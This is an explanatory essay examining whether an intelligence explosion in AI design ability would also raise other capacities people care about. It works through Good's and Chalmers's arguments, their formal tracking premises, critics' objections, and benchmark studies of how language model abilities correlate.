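# Would an intelligence explosion bring gains in the abilities people care about?

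## What an intelligence explosion is, and what else would have to grow

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine ability in which each generation of systems designs a more able one. The idea dates from the 1960s. For decades it appeared mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums, and academic philosophers took it up late. By the end of 2026 it had become a practical worry. AI companies use their systems to help build the next ones, and people argue in public about whether to slow that work.

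Most of the public argument is about whether such growth will happen, with less attention to what exactly would grow. Machines might become enormously better at designing machines while improving little at medicine, diplomacy or moral judgement, and such an explosion would matter much less than the name suggests.

### Good's argument

The statistician Irving John Good gave the idea its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper that many people date to 1965. In steps, it runs like this:

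1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People often leave out this condition when they quote the passage.

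The philosopher David Chalmers spells out the reasoning behind step 4 in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine more intelligent than humans is also a better designer than humans, so it can design something more intelligent than anything humans can design. Since humans designed the machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same. The chain continues only if each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, and if each machine uses that ability.

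The four steps don't settle how fast all this would go. Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which computers design faster computers. Suppose that processor speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and that the designers run on those processors. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. Chalmers says that physics would stop this well short of infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can reach infinity at a definite date only if the time for one trip round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches such a date. So an explosion need not reach infinity, and Chalmers requires only machines at least as far beyond the most intelligent human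 as that human is beyond a mouse.

### One quantity or many

Good defined his first machine as better than people at everything. Each later machine is "better" than the last, but only improvement at design keeps the chain going. To conclude that human intelligence would fall behind in every area, one has to assume that design skill and other intellectual skills are a single thing, or at least that they rise together. This assumption is easy to miss because the word "intelligence" covers both.

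Researchers disagree about whether human intelligence is a single thing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many researchers take this as evidence of a general intelligence behind the separate skills. Others regard general intelligence as an artefact of the statistics. Chalmers records both views and then raises further doubts, which are more serious for non-humans. There may be many ways of rating a thinker, none of which deserves to be called *the* measure of intelligence. There may be one good measure for humans that makes no sense for machines. Or the measure may make sense for machines, but the skills that go together in people may not go together in them. For example, very fast and accurate arithmetic would suggest other talents in a person, but it doesn't in a pocket calculator.

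Chalmers's paper drew 26 commentaries in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and several challenged him on this point. According to Awret's (2012) *Introduction* to the symposium, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter wanted a better definition of universal intelligence before anyone spoke of it exploding. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn thought a better definition would be hard to find, since what counts as information depends on context. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that a human-centred measure will at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion on that measure would still be enormously significant. That seems right, but humans care about many things, and the reply leaves open which of them, and how many, the measure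 would capture.

### Two capacities in place of one

Chalmers himself avoids the difficulty by dropping the word "intelligence". He refers instead to capacities, meaning specific abilities or states that can be compared between systems, and divides the role of "intelligence" between two of them.

He calls the first G. It is a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that an increase in it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. If one system has 10 percent more G than another, the best system it can build has at least 10 percent more G than the best the other can build. His example is programming. It is not unreasonable to think that people can build systems that program better than people do, and that those systems could build even better ones.

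H is a capacity that people care about. If H rises with G, even loosely, an explosion in G also raises H. Otherwise, G explodes without raising H. Chalmers gives a formal version of this argument that specifies how loose the link between G and H can be.

In Good's argument intelligence plays both parts, so the question of a link never comes up. With two letters it is unavoidable, and it comes up separately for each thing one might put in the place of H. Chalmers's list of these is short and rather mixed:

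- doing science
- doing philosophy
- creating weapons
- taking over the world
- bringing about world peace
- being happy

People hope for some of these capacities and dread others, and "care about" must cover both. Chalmers thinks many or most of them do not amplify themselves. Happiness is the clearest example, since being happier does not make a machine better at making happy machines. Such capacities can explode only if they are linked to something else that explodes. He finds such a link more plausible at first sight for science than for happiness, but he insists that whether it exists is a substantive question for every capacity.

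The two-letter version also requires less than Good's. We only need to compare systems at particular abilities, such as programming or proving theorems, without defining intelligence or placing people and machines on a single scale of it. Even this comparison may be hard for "doing philosophy".

### Three ways to fall short

An intelligence explosion is worth caring about only if a capacity amplifies itself, its growth also increases the capacities that matter, and systems use the capacities they have. Chalmers identifies an obstacle to each of these conditions.

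A *structural* obstacle stops the amplification. The capacity may have an upper limit, people may not be good enough to start the process, or each round may yield less than the one before. A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley gave teaching as an example. No one expects a "teaching explosion", but the same argument would predict one. A superteacher, who surpasses all existing teachers at every part of teaching, could train even better teachers, because training teachers is part of teaching. Chalmers suggests that this doesn't lead to an explosion because a teacher who is 10 percent better need not turn out pupils who teach 10 percent better, and because the human brain limits what teaching can do. Shrinking returns can end the process quite early. If a first gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the total never passes about 21 percent.

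With a *correlation* obstacle, one ability keeps growing but the others don't grow with it. For example, a company's recruiters could be very good at spotting good recruiters. Each intake would hire a better one, and after ten years the recruiting department would be excellent, but the company's products might be no better than before. Chalmers's own example is programming ability that grows explosively without improving the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace.

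*Manifestation* obstacles keep a system from using a capacity it has. A trained cook, for example, may not want to cook or may have no ingredients. Chalmers divides these obstacles into motivational ones, such as a decision by people or by the machines not to build the next generation, and situational ones, such as war or an energy shortage.

Chalmers considers manifestation the most serious of the three, and motives the most likely reason an explosion would not occur. His critics have mostly raised structural objections. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander, in Awret's summary, argues that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing gains in design ability. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the idea rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders, including Chalmers, have not supported well enough. The public debate in 2026 is similar. *Does it really matter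 if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, lists the sceptics' main arguments, all of which are reasons to doubt that G will take off: AI still automates only short pieces of AI research, returns diminish, each step takes more money and computing power than the last, and there is no sign yet of acceleration.

The correlation between different capacities has had less attention, although Chalmers calls its extent an open question. He suspects that enough capacities go together to make any intelligence explosion an interesting one, but he wrote that in 2010, when there were hardly any systems to check it on.

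### Ability, use and outcome

Chalmers's third obstacle depends on a distinction between having an ability and using it. In his account, someone with the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. He admits that the line is blurry, and that one might class limited resources as either a lack of ability or an unfavourable circumstance. For example, a chemist without a laboratory might lack the ability to run an experiment, or she might have the ability but lack the circumstances to use it.

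Even when an AI system uses an ability, the outcome also depends on people and institutions outside it. If it designs a vaccine, whether fewer people fall ill still depends on trials, factories, regulators, and people's willingness to be vaccinated. For similar reasons, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that AI will speed up research unevenly. It predicts a large speed-up in mathematics and computer science, where reasoning and simulation can accomplish a lot, and a smaller one in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. It expects human decisions to lag further still.

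The essay illustrates the lag by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a very different and much riskier course. The Kennedy in the example has the same judgement as the real one but less time to use it, so the outcome could easily be worse.

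Chalmers's list mixes these things together. Doing science is fairly clearly an ability. Bringing about world peace is an ability only in an extended sense, because success depends on what many other people choose to do. Being happy is a state, and is on the list because one system can be happier than another. A link from G to an ability therefore does not guarantee the outcome people wanted the ability for.

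### Where AI stands in late 2026

Most of the figures people quote about AI concern ability, and many come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which lets researchers compare systems. These systems are mostly language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. They produce answers, computer code and commands to other programs by making such predictions repeatedly. Developers then improve the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

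In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the performance of Anthropic's Claude models on well-specified tasks is now improving about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Humans still direct the work, and METR concludes that AI alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

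The usual candidate for G is therefore the ability to do AI research, which is broader than the programming in Chalmers's example. GovAI describes an intelligence explosion as the result of automating that research, with years of AI progress happening in months or less, and Ord starts from the same loop. "AI progress" is as broad a phrase here as Good's "better machines". METR's estimate is narrower because it covers well-specified tasks, and most items on Chalmers's list would be hard to specify.

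## The argument that other abilities would grow too

Chalmers first makes the argument in ordinary words, then adds a page of definitions and a short proof, which he invites readers uninterested in formal details to skip. The informal version doesn't specify how close the link must be between G, the capacity that amplifies itself, and H, the capacity people care about. A very loose link is enough for the proof, but perhaps not for the explosion people have in mind.

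Chalmers gave an earlier version of the argument as a lecture in New York. Massimo Pigliucci, who heard it, complained on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), that Chalmers had tied an unspecified quantity G to an unspecified set of capacities by an unspecified mathematical function. The published paper gives the conditions the function must meet. It still deliberately leaves G and H unspecified, because the proof is supposed to work for any pair of capacities that meets those conditions.

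### Capacities as numbers

Chalmers starts by defining a parameter as a rule that gives every cognitive system, human or artificial, a positive number. A parameter *measures* a capacity if one system gets a higher number than another exactly when it has more of the capacity. He adds in brackets that one might also want the size of the numbers to match the degree of the capacity in some sense, a condition that matters a lot to the argument.

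He then defines two ways in which one parameter can be linked to another. G *strictly tracks* H in a class of systems if, whenever system a has more G than system b,

H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

A system with three times the G then has at least three times the H. G *loosely tracks* H if, for any level of H, there is a level of G above which every system in the class exceeds that level of H. The class must also contain systems above that level of G, because otherwise a claim about all of them would be true merely because there are none.

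Loose tracking allows H to lag far behind G, stand still for many generations, or even fall for a while, as long as it eventually passes each level and stays above it. But the definition covers every system in the class. Loose tracking can still hold if one brilliant programmer is hopeless at chemistry, because one can set the required level of G above that programmer's. It would fail if there were an endless supply of ever more brilliant programmers, all hopeless at chemistry.

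Chalmers also paraphrases loose tracking as the claim that raising G far enough will always raise H at least a little. This is easy to misread as allowing H to gain a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, in which case H would keep increasing but its total gain would never reach 1. The formal definition excludes this case, so the small increases in the paraphrase must not shrink in this way.

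The last ingredient is G′, pronounced "G prime". For any system x, G′(x) is the highest G among the systems that x has the capacity to create. If G is programming ability and x is a team of programmers, G(x) is how well the team programs, and G′(x) is how well the best artificial programmer it could build would program. G is self-amplifying relative to x if two things hold:

- G′(x) is greater than G(x), so x can build something better than itself.
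- G strictly tracks G′ in the systems *downstream* from x, meaning those that a chain of creation starting from x can reach, with more G at every link.

The word "downstream" limits Chalmers's claim to minds built in the chain, so the proportion doesn't have to hold for every possible mind.

### Two premises and a proof

With these definitions the argument needs only two premises:

1. G is self-amplifying relative to us.
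2. G loosely tracks H in systems downstream from us.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be systems with G far beyond human levels (G++) and systems with H far beyond human levels (H++).

1. Call ourselves AI₀. By premise 1 we can create a system with more G than we have. Call it AI₁, and let δ be the ratio of its G to ours. δ is greater than 1.
2. AI₁ has δ times our G. Because G strictly tracks G′, the best system AI₁ can create has at least δ times the G of the best system we can create.
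3. The best system we can create has at least as much G as AI₁, since we can create AI₁. So AI₁ can create a system, AI₂, with at least δ times the G of AI₁.
4. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to each of its successors. After n generations G can be at least δⁿ times ours, and this passes any number you like if n is large enough.
5. By premise 2, any level of H comes with some high enough level of G, and the chain can reach that level of G.

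Chalmers asks for strict tracking in premise 1 but only loose tracking in premise 2. Premise 1 needs strict tracking because the chain uses the link between G and G′ in every generation, so any shortfall compounds and can grow until it stops the chain. Loose tracking is enough for premise 2 because the argument uses the link between G and H only once, at the end, to infer how much H a very high G brings.

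The proof treats "us" as one system with one amount of G, so anyone applying it has to decide whom "us" refers to. People build AI systems in large teams. If G′(us) is what those teams can build, then G(us) should be the teams' ability too. A program that outdoes the best individual programmer hasn't yet met the first condition if a company of programmers still outdoes it.

The phrase "absent defeaters" also drew an objection from Pigliucci, who thought, in Rationally Speaking, that it reduced the argument to the claim that something is true unless something else proves it false. This would be a fair complaint if a defeater were anything that prevents an explosion, but in the paper Chalmers uses the word only for manifestation obstacles, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. An upper limit on G or a missing link between G and H would instead make a premise false. Someone who rejects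 the conclusion therefore has to say which premise is wrong or which defeater to expect.

### Weaker premises that still work

Few people would bet on the two premises exactly as they stand. Chalmers points out several ways to weaken them.

The links need to hold in only one type of downstream system, such as one family of designs. Perhaps programming and scientific reasoning are correlated in some designs but not in others. Then a chain that stays within the first group still leads to an explosion in both. But premise 1 must also hold within that type, so its systems must be able to build better systems *of the same type*. The builders must also keep choosing that type. If another design is better at programming but lacks scientific ability, a company that only needs programming may well choose it, and the designs in which the two abilities are correlated won't get built.

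A second weakening replaces H with H′, the capacity to create systems that have H. A machine may have no talent for composing music and still be able to design a machine that composes. In such a case H appears in what Chalmers calls a line of offshoots, while the main line goes on getting better at design. He thinks this helps with happiness in particular. But it also adds a decision. When G tracks H directly, every machine far enough down the chain has a lot of H, whether or not anyone wanted it to. When G tracks only H′, someone has to choose to build the offshoots. (Whether the builders would know how is a separate matter.)

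G and H can also amplify each other. G need not be able to amplify itself alone, as long as high values of both lead to significantly higher values of each. Suppose a designer can build a system whose G and H are both 10 percent higher than the weaker of the designer's own two. If both start at 1, both grow by 10 percent per generation. If something holds H at 1, G rises to 1.1 and stops. So wherever H is essential to the growth of G, either both explode or neither does. For such an H, the correlation obstacle becomes a structural obstacle.

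Finally, the proportion has to hold for only a limited number of generations. If a hundredfold increase in G counts as G++, it has to hold for as many generations as it takes to multiply G by 100, which Chalmers gives as the logarithm of 100 to the base δ. If H++ needs a hundredfold increase in H, and this takes a thousandfold increase in G, he gives the number as the logarithm of 1,000 to the same base.

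### Three links compared

If human G is 1 and each generation has 10 percent more G than the one before, so that δ is 1.1, then G passes 100 in generation 49 and 1,000 in generation 73.

Here are three possible links between G and H, each of which also sets the human level of H at 1. In the first, H is proportional to G. In the second, H = 1 + log₁₀(G), so every tenfold increase in G adds 1 to H. In the third, H = 2 − 1/G.

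| Generation | G | H = G | H = 1 + log₁₀(G) | H = 2 − 1/G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.41 | 1.61 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 2.03 | 1.91 |
| 49 | 107 | 107 | 3.03 | 1.991 |
| 73 | 1,051 | 1,051 | 4.02 | 1.999 |

The proportional link satisfies strict tracking, and H explodes along with G.

The logarithmic link satisfies only loose tracking. H has no ceiling, since it exceeds any level y once G exceeds 10 to the power y − 1, so H++ follows by premise 2. But H gains only about 0.04 per generation. After 73 generations, G is a thousand times the human level and H is four times the human level. A hundredfold increase in H takes 2,392 generations, by which time G is about 1 followed by 99 zeros. Physical limits would probably end the process long before then.

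The third link fails even loose tracking, because H never passes 2 however high G goes. For the first 20 generations, though, it gives a higher H than the logarithmic link, which has no ceiling. Anyone who judged the two links from those generations alone would wrongly expect the third to stay ahead.

H can also make large gains when it has a ceiling. If H = 201 − 200/G, H can never pass 201, so G does not loosely track it, yet H passes 100 in generation 8. For practical purposes, this link is far better than the logarithmic one, even though the logarithmic one passes the formal test. Loose tracking ensures that H eventually reaches a high level, but how fast it rises depends on the shape of the link over the range of G that machines will actually reach.

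The proof measures progress in generations and doesn't specify how long each one takes. Seventy-three generations would take a lifetime at one a year, but about six years at one a month. Chalmers's "soon" depends on an additional premise, that machines beyond the human level will run on much faster hardware than brains do. Without such a premise, steady percentage growth can be quite slow. Thorstad points out that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and twenty years even for a quantity that doubles every two years. Growth at a constant percentage accelerates only in the sense that each step adds more than the last, while the percentage rate, which is what people usually mean by a growth rate, stays the same.

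### The choice of scale

The difference between the three links looks like a fact about machines. It is partly a fact about the numbers one has chosen.

By Chalmers's definition, a parameter measures a capacity if it ranks systems correctly, and many different scales give the same ranking. Under the logarithmic link, we can define a new scale, K = 10^(H − 1), which equals G. A system with more H than another also has more K, so K measures the same capacity as H. For the same machines, this capacity grows by 10 percent per generation and explodes on the K scale, but rises by only 0.04 per generation on the H scale.

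A ceiling can disappear in the same way. If H = 2 − 1/G, H stays below 2, but the scale K = 1/(2 − H) equals G and rises without limit. This works as long as no system of any kind has an H of 2 or more. Chalmers counts G as tracking a capacity if it tracks any one parameter that measures the capacity. If a parameter only had to rank systems correctly, premise 2 would be very easy to satisfy, because wherever more G always came with more H, one could usually find a scale on which H rises in proportion to G.

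The same kind of rescaling also works against premise 1, as Chalmers notes. He says that almost any measure on which the argument works can be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, into one on which it fails. If G is replaced with 1 + log₁₀(G) in the example above, the first generation gains 4.1 percent and the second 4.0 percent. The percentage gains keep shrinking, so the measure is no longer self-amplifying and the proof fails at its second step, even though the same machines are built in the same order.

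His remedy is to allow only measures that fit well enough with intuitive ones, so that "far beyond human level" means roughly what people take it to mean. This makes the optional part of his definition necessary. The remedy is easy to apply to some capacities because there is something natural to count, such as patients cured. But for a capacity like doing philosophy, I doubt anyone can intuitively tell "twice as good" from "ten times as good".

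Thorstad's evidence shows how much the choice of scale matters. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of five tasks: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. This is the same logarithmic link as before, with computing power in place of G. For chess and Go, however, the survey measures performance by Elo rating, which is itself logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so the same improvement is linear in rating and exponential in odds. For weather forecasts, the linear description seems more natural, since people mostly want forecasts to be right more often.

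Thorstad also points to transistor counts, which rose in the best circuits from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. That is an increase of about 33 million times, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. On the logarithmic link, the same increase raises H from 1 to about 8.5. Thorstad asks anyone who prefers the larger figure to name the kind of intelligence that grew so much and explain why its growth should bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. This request is reasonable and hard to meet with a single measure.

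Separating G from H allows a different measure for each, which also helps with Dennett's worry about human-centred measures. This is the only concrete objection that Chalmers finds in Dennett's *The Mystery of David Chalmers* (2012). Chalmers replies that such a measure still captures something people care about, and that the argument may work on a less human-centred measure that people did not devise. The first reply is a good defence of a measure of H, but it doesn't support a measure of G, which has to amplify itself and need not interest anyone. The measure of G can be far less human-centred than the measure of H, but the link between them then needs its own evidence.

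### Turing, teachers and the first premise

Most of the critics challenged premise 1. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of gains, each exponentially smaller than the last, approaches a limit. Chalmers answers that he has ruled this out by definition, since each system in his series exceeds its maker by at least the same fixed amount. His reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether real systems will form such a series, as he acknowledges. He says he is mildly disappointed that none of the commentators examined the proportionality thesis closely, because he thinks the success of his argument may depend largely on it.

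Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is a comparison between Alan Turing, the mathematician and computing pioneer, and an average person. Chalmers suggests that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. So small differences between designers seem to make large differences in what they design.

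Thorstad has two objections to Chalmers's example of Turing. First, it comes from a single, favourable period, when computing was new and the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Sceptics can agree that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. Second, Thorstad argues that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example is no evidence that more intelligence brings more design ability.

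Thorstad argues that taking G to be design ability does not save the two-letter version from the second complaint. The example would then have to show that Turing's machines were much better designers than whatever an average person would have built, and it is not obvious that they could design anything at all. It is also not obvious that Turing's lead over the average person was small, and his work looks like good evidence that it was large. Thorstad seems to be right, because Premise 1 concerns how much G the product has, while the Turing example is about how important the product is. The objection leaves the proof intact, but it removes the only historical case Chalmers offers for its strongest assumption.

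Chalmers also argues that even if returns diminish, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a later assessment of the philosophers' criticism, similarly takes a middle position. It treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could soon change the abilities of AI models in ways that matter for safety. A change of that size would need far fewer generations than the 49 or 73 in the example.

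The superteacher parody helps test where the argument can fail. The argument from "teaching teachers is a kind of teaching" to a "teaching explosion" has the same form as Good's, so the form alone cannot make Good's convincing. In Chalmers's terms, teaching fails premise 1, and it may fail both halves. Chalmers doubts that any simple extension of ordinary teacher training would produce a superteacher, so G′(us) may not exceed G(us). It is also doubtful that pupils' abilities would increase in proportion to their teachers'. He allows that AI design may differ from teaching in both respects, but someone has to show that it does. Even if each generation of teachers did train a better one, it would take a further argument to show that H also increases, for example that schoolchildren learn more chemistry.

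### How much the conclusion claims

The economist Robin Hanson objected instead that the conclusion is too weak to matter. According to Chalmers, Hanson thinks other sources of growth would lead to superintelligence anyway, such as cultural development and the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade. Chalmers replies that Hanson ignores how long this growth would take. At three points per decade, IQ scores would rise 90 points in 300 years, which might take people past today's most intelligent human, but by far less than the gap between a human and a mouse. Culture may already have produced a gain that large, but it took something like 100,000 years, and Chalmers sees no argument that it will do so again within centuries.

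Chalmers clearly has the stronger argument about the Flynn effect. But his reply depends on the gains coming "within centuries", and the formal proof gives no dates. The proof's own conclusion is only that H will be very high at some point if nothing gets in the way, and Hanson has reason to find that unexciting. The conclusion becomes striking only if generations are short and H rises steeply with G.

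Hutter also questioned what it would mean for intelligence to explode, and whether anyone could observe an explosion from the inside or the outside. If everything in a world sped up equally, its inhabitants would notice no change. Chalmers accepts this for a perfectly uniform speed-up, but he expects that some slower processes would remain for comparison. He also agrees with Hutter that it is hard to distinguish being faster from being more intelligent. His example is a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved in five years. He says such a being is to us at least as we are to a dog, if not as we are to a mouse. His original argument stipulated that speed alone does not count as intelligence, and in his reply he is content to leave the boundary to stipulation.

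The stipulation makes a difference to H. Suppose that H is the ability to prove theorems. Faster hardware doesn't change H if H measures which theorems a system could prove given unlimited time. But if H measures how many theorems the system proves in a year, doubling its speed doubles H, even if it has become no better at mathematics. So when an ability can sensibly be measured by output per year, speed provides some link between G and H even if skills do not carry over from one to the other. Speed provides no such link when the machine cannot do the task at all.

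### What Chalmers claims for the second premise

None of the critics said much against premise 2, and Chalmers doesn't claim to have established it. He expects a measure of intelligence to correlate well with some capacities, perhaps calculation, and less well with others, perhaps wisdom. He calls the extent to which cognitive capacities correlate "a substantive open question".

His guess that enough of them will correlate rests mainly on H′, the ability to create systems that have a given capacity. Where design ability correlates only weakly with the capacity itself, he finds it plausible that it correlates more strongly with H′. He also thinks there is at least an initial case that several interesting capacities would explode if nothing prevented it. He offers no measurements for either claim, and refining the definitions cannot replace testing machines to find out which capacities rise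 together in them, and how steeply.

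## How closely AI abilities rise together

Researchers can now check Chalmers's guess that enough capacities go together, because public tables list the scores of hundreds of language models on tests of mathematics, coding, science, office work and much else. If the abilities people care about rise with the abilities needed to build better AI, the models at the top of one table should also be near the top of the others, and they mostly are. It is much harder to find out why, but the reason determines whether the pattern would continue through an intelligence explosion.

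### Rankings on different tests

A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models finish first to fifth on a coding test. On a mathematics test, the third model comes first, the top two each drop one place, and the last two stay where they were. The rank correlation is then 0.7.

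Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, calculated the rank correlation for every pair in a set of benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and found a median of 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So a model's rank on one mathematics test predicts its rank on another only slightly better than it predicts its rank on a coding test. These figures are rough, because two benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included as a pair.

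Benchmark scores rise together regularly enough that a model's known scores can be used to predict its missing ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Less than a quarter of the possible scores were available. They hid some of the known scores and predicted them from the rest, with a typical error of 4.6 points. Describing each model by two numbers gave the best predictions. They then predicted scores for 27 newly released models, using five scores from each model and otherwise only data from before its release. The typical error was only 4.8 points. A chance pattern in the old data would not have predicted the new models' scores this well.

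A high rank correlation, though, is weaker evidence for Chalmers's second premise than it looks, because it can show that H rises with G but not how far. All three links in the earlier table, including the one with a ceiling, would give a rank correlation of exactly 1, because more G always comes with more H.

### One main dimension

Principal component analysis summarises many correlations at once. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. If one number per model were enough to reproduce every score, the first component would account for all the variation.

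The result depends directly on the correlations. For k tests that all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

A single dimension can explain 10 percent of the differences between models on ten unrelated tests, and 76 percent if the tests all correlate with each other at 0.73. A report that one dimension explains three quarters of the differences therefore mostly restates that the tests correlate at about 0.7, and one shouldn't count it as separate evidence.

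Psychologists have used such methods on people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a general factor behind scores on mental tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people. (The "G" in the title is this general factor, not Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity.) The share for language models is usually higher. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac tested 591 models on 12 tests. They found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests and a general factor that accounted for 66 percent of the variation. They preferred to call this factor general *achievement* rather than intelligence, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than skill with new problems.

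Later analyses of newer models give similar or higher figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports 79 percent for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. A model run at several effort levels counts as several configurations. Krakauer finds 90 percent, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks.

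Zhu's result is the most relevant to what people want from AI, because four of his twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that take many steps with software tools. These four did not form a separate dimension under a rule he had fixed before looking at the data. However, when he predicted a model's score on each of them from its other scores, using three numbers per model was slightly more accurate than using one. The same was true of the other eight benchmarks, but the advantage reversed when he used prediction methods based on decision trees. The scores seem to have a little more than one dimension, but the extra part is not specific to the work benchmarks.

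Models that are creative in one domain tend to be creative in others. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tests 83 models in six creative domains and finds that a single dimension accounts for 81.5 percent of the variation. Reasoning scores explain little of this, since the share is still 76.8 percent after a correction for reasoning ability. But the correction doesn't account for the many other differences between the models, such as their age.

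The Epoch Capabilities Index treats ability as a single dimension and combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model. It estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark, assuming that scores follow an S-shaped curve, near the bottom when a benchmark is much too hard for a model and near the top when it is much too easy. This puts two models on the same scale even if they share no benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale by setting one older model at 130 and a newer one at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 in Celsius, so gaps on the scale are meaningful but ratios are not. A model at 165 is not 10 percent more capable than one at 150. The index therefore cannot test strict tracking, which is a claim about ratios.

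Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component gives every benchmark a positive weight but accounts for only about half the variation in scores, much less than in the other analyses. One likely reason is that the benchmarks are more varied, including video, computer use and a factory-building game. Epoch also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have raised or lowered that share.

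Epoch also found a weak second component, which it calls "Claudiness". Models that score high on it do well at office tasks and operating a computer, but poorly at video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. The component is statistically barely distinguishable from noise, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding and on models that carry out tasks.

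Krakauer thinks that abilities have started to separate more generally. On four benchmarks, the first component accounts for 92 percent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among those from the next half-year, and 64 percent among those released after September 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. The last figure comes from four models, which he acknowledges is far too few to establish anything. Zhu's figure of 79 percent, from a much larger set of models in July 2026, shows no sign of a sharp drop.

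Krakauer also removes the first component and examines the correlations that remain. Seven of the ten are negative, and the average is −0.24, which he takes as evidence of specialised abilities beneath the general one. But much of this pattern results from removing the component, which is nearly an equal-weighted average of the five tests. A model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others, and this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that remain positive are more informative. Competition mathematics is still positively correlated with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic with coding.

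### Later models are better at almost everything

Among children aged 4 to 16, shoe size would correlate strongly with vocabulary because both grow with age, but among children of the same age it would hardly correlate at all. Comparing AI models released years apart poses the same problem. Epoch AI notes that METR's measurements run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

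The standard correction is the partial correlation. If x and y are scores on two tests and t is the release date, the correlation between x and y with the date held constant is

(r_xy − r_xt × r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²)).

Suppose two tests correlate at 0.73, Epoch's median, and each correlates with release date at 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration. The partial correlation between the tests, controlling for release date, is (0.73 − 0.64) / 0.36, or 0.25. Release date would then account for most of the apparent link between the two abilities.

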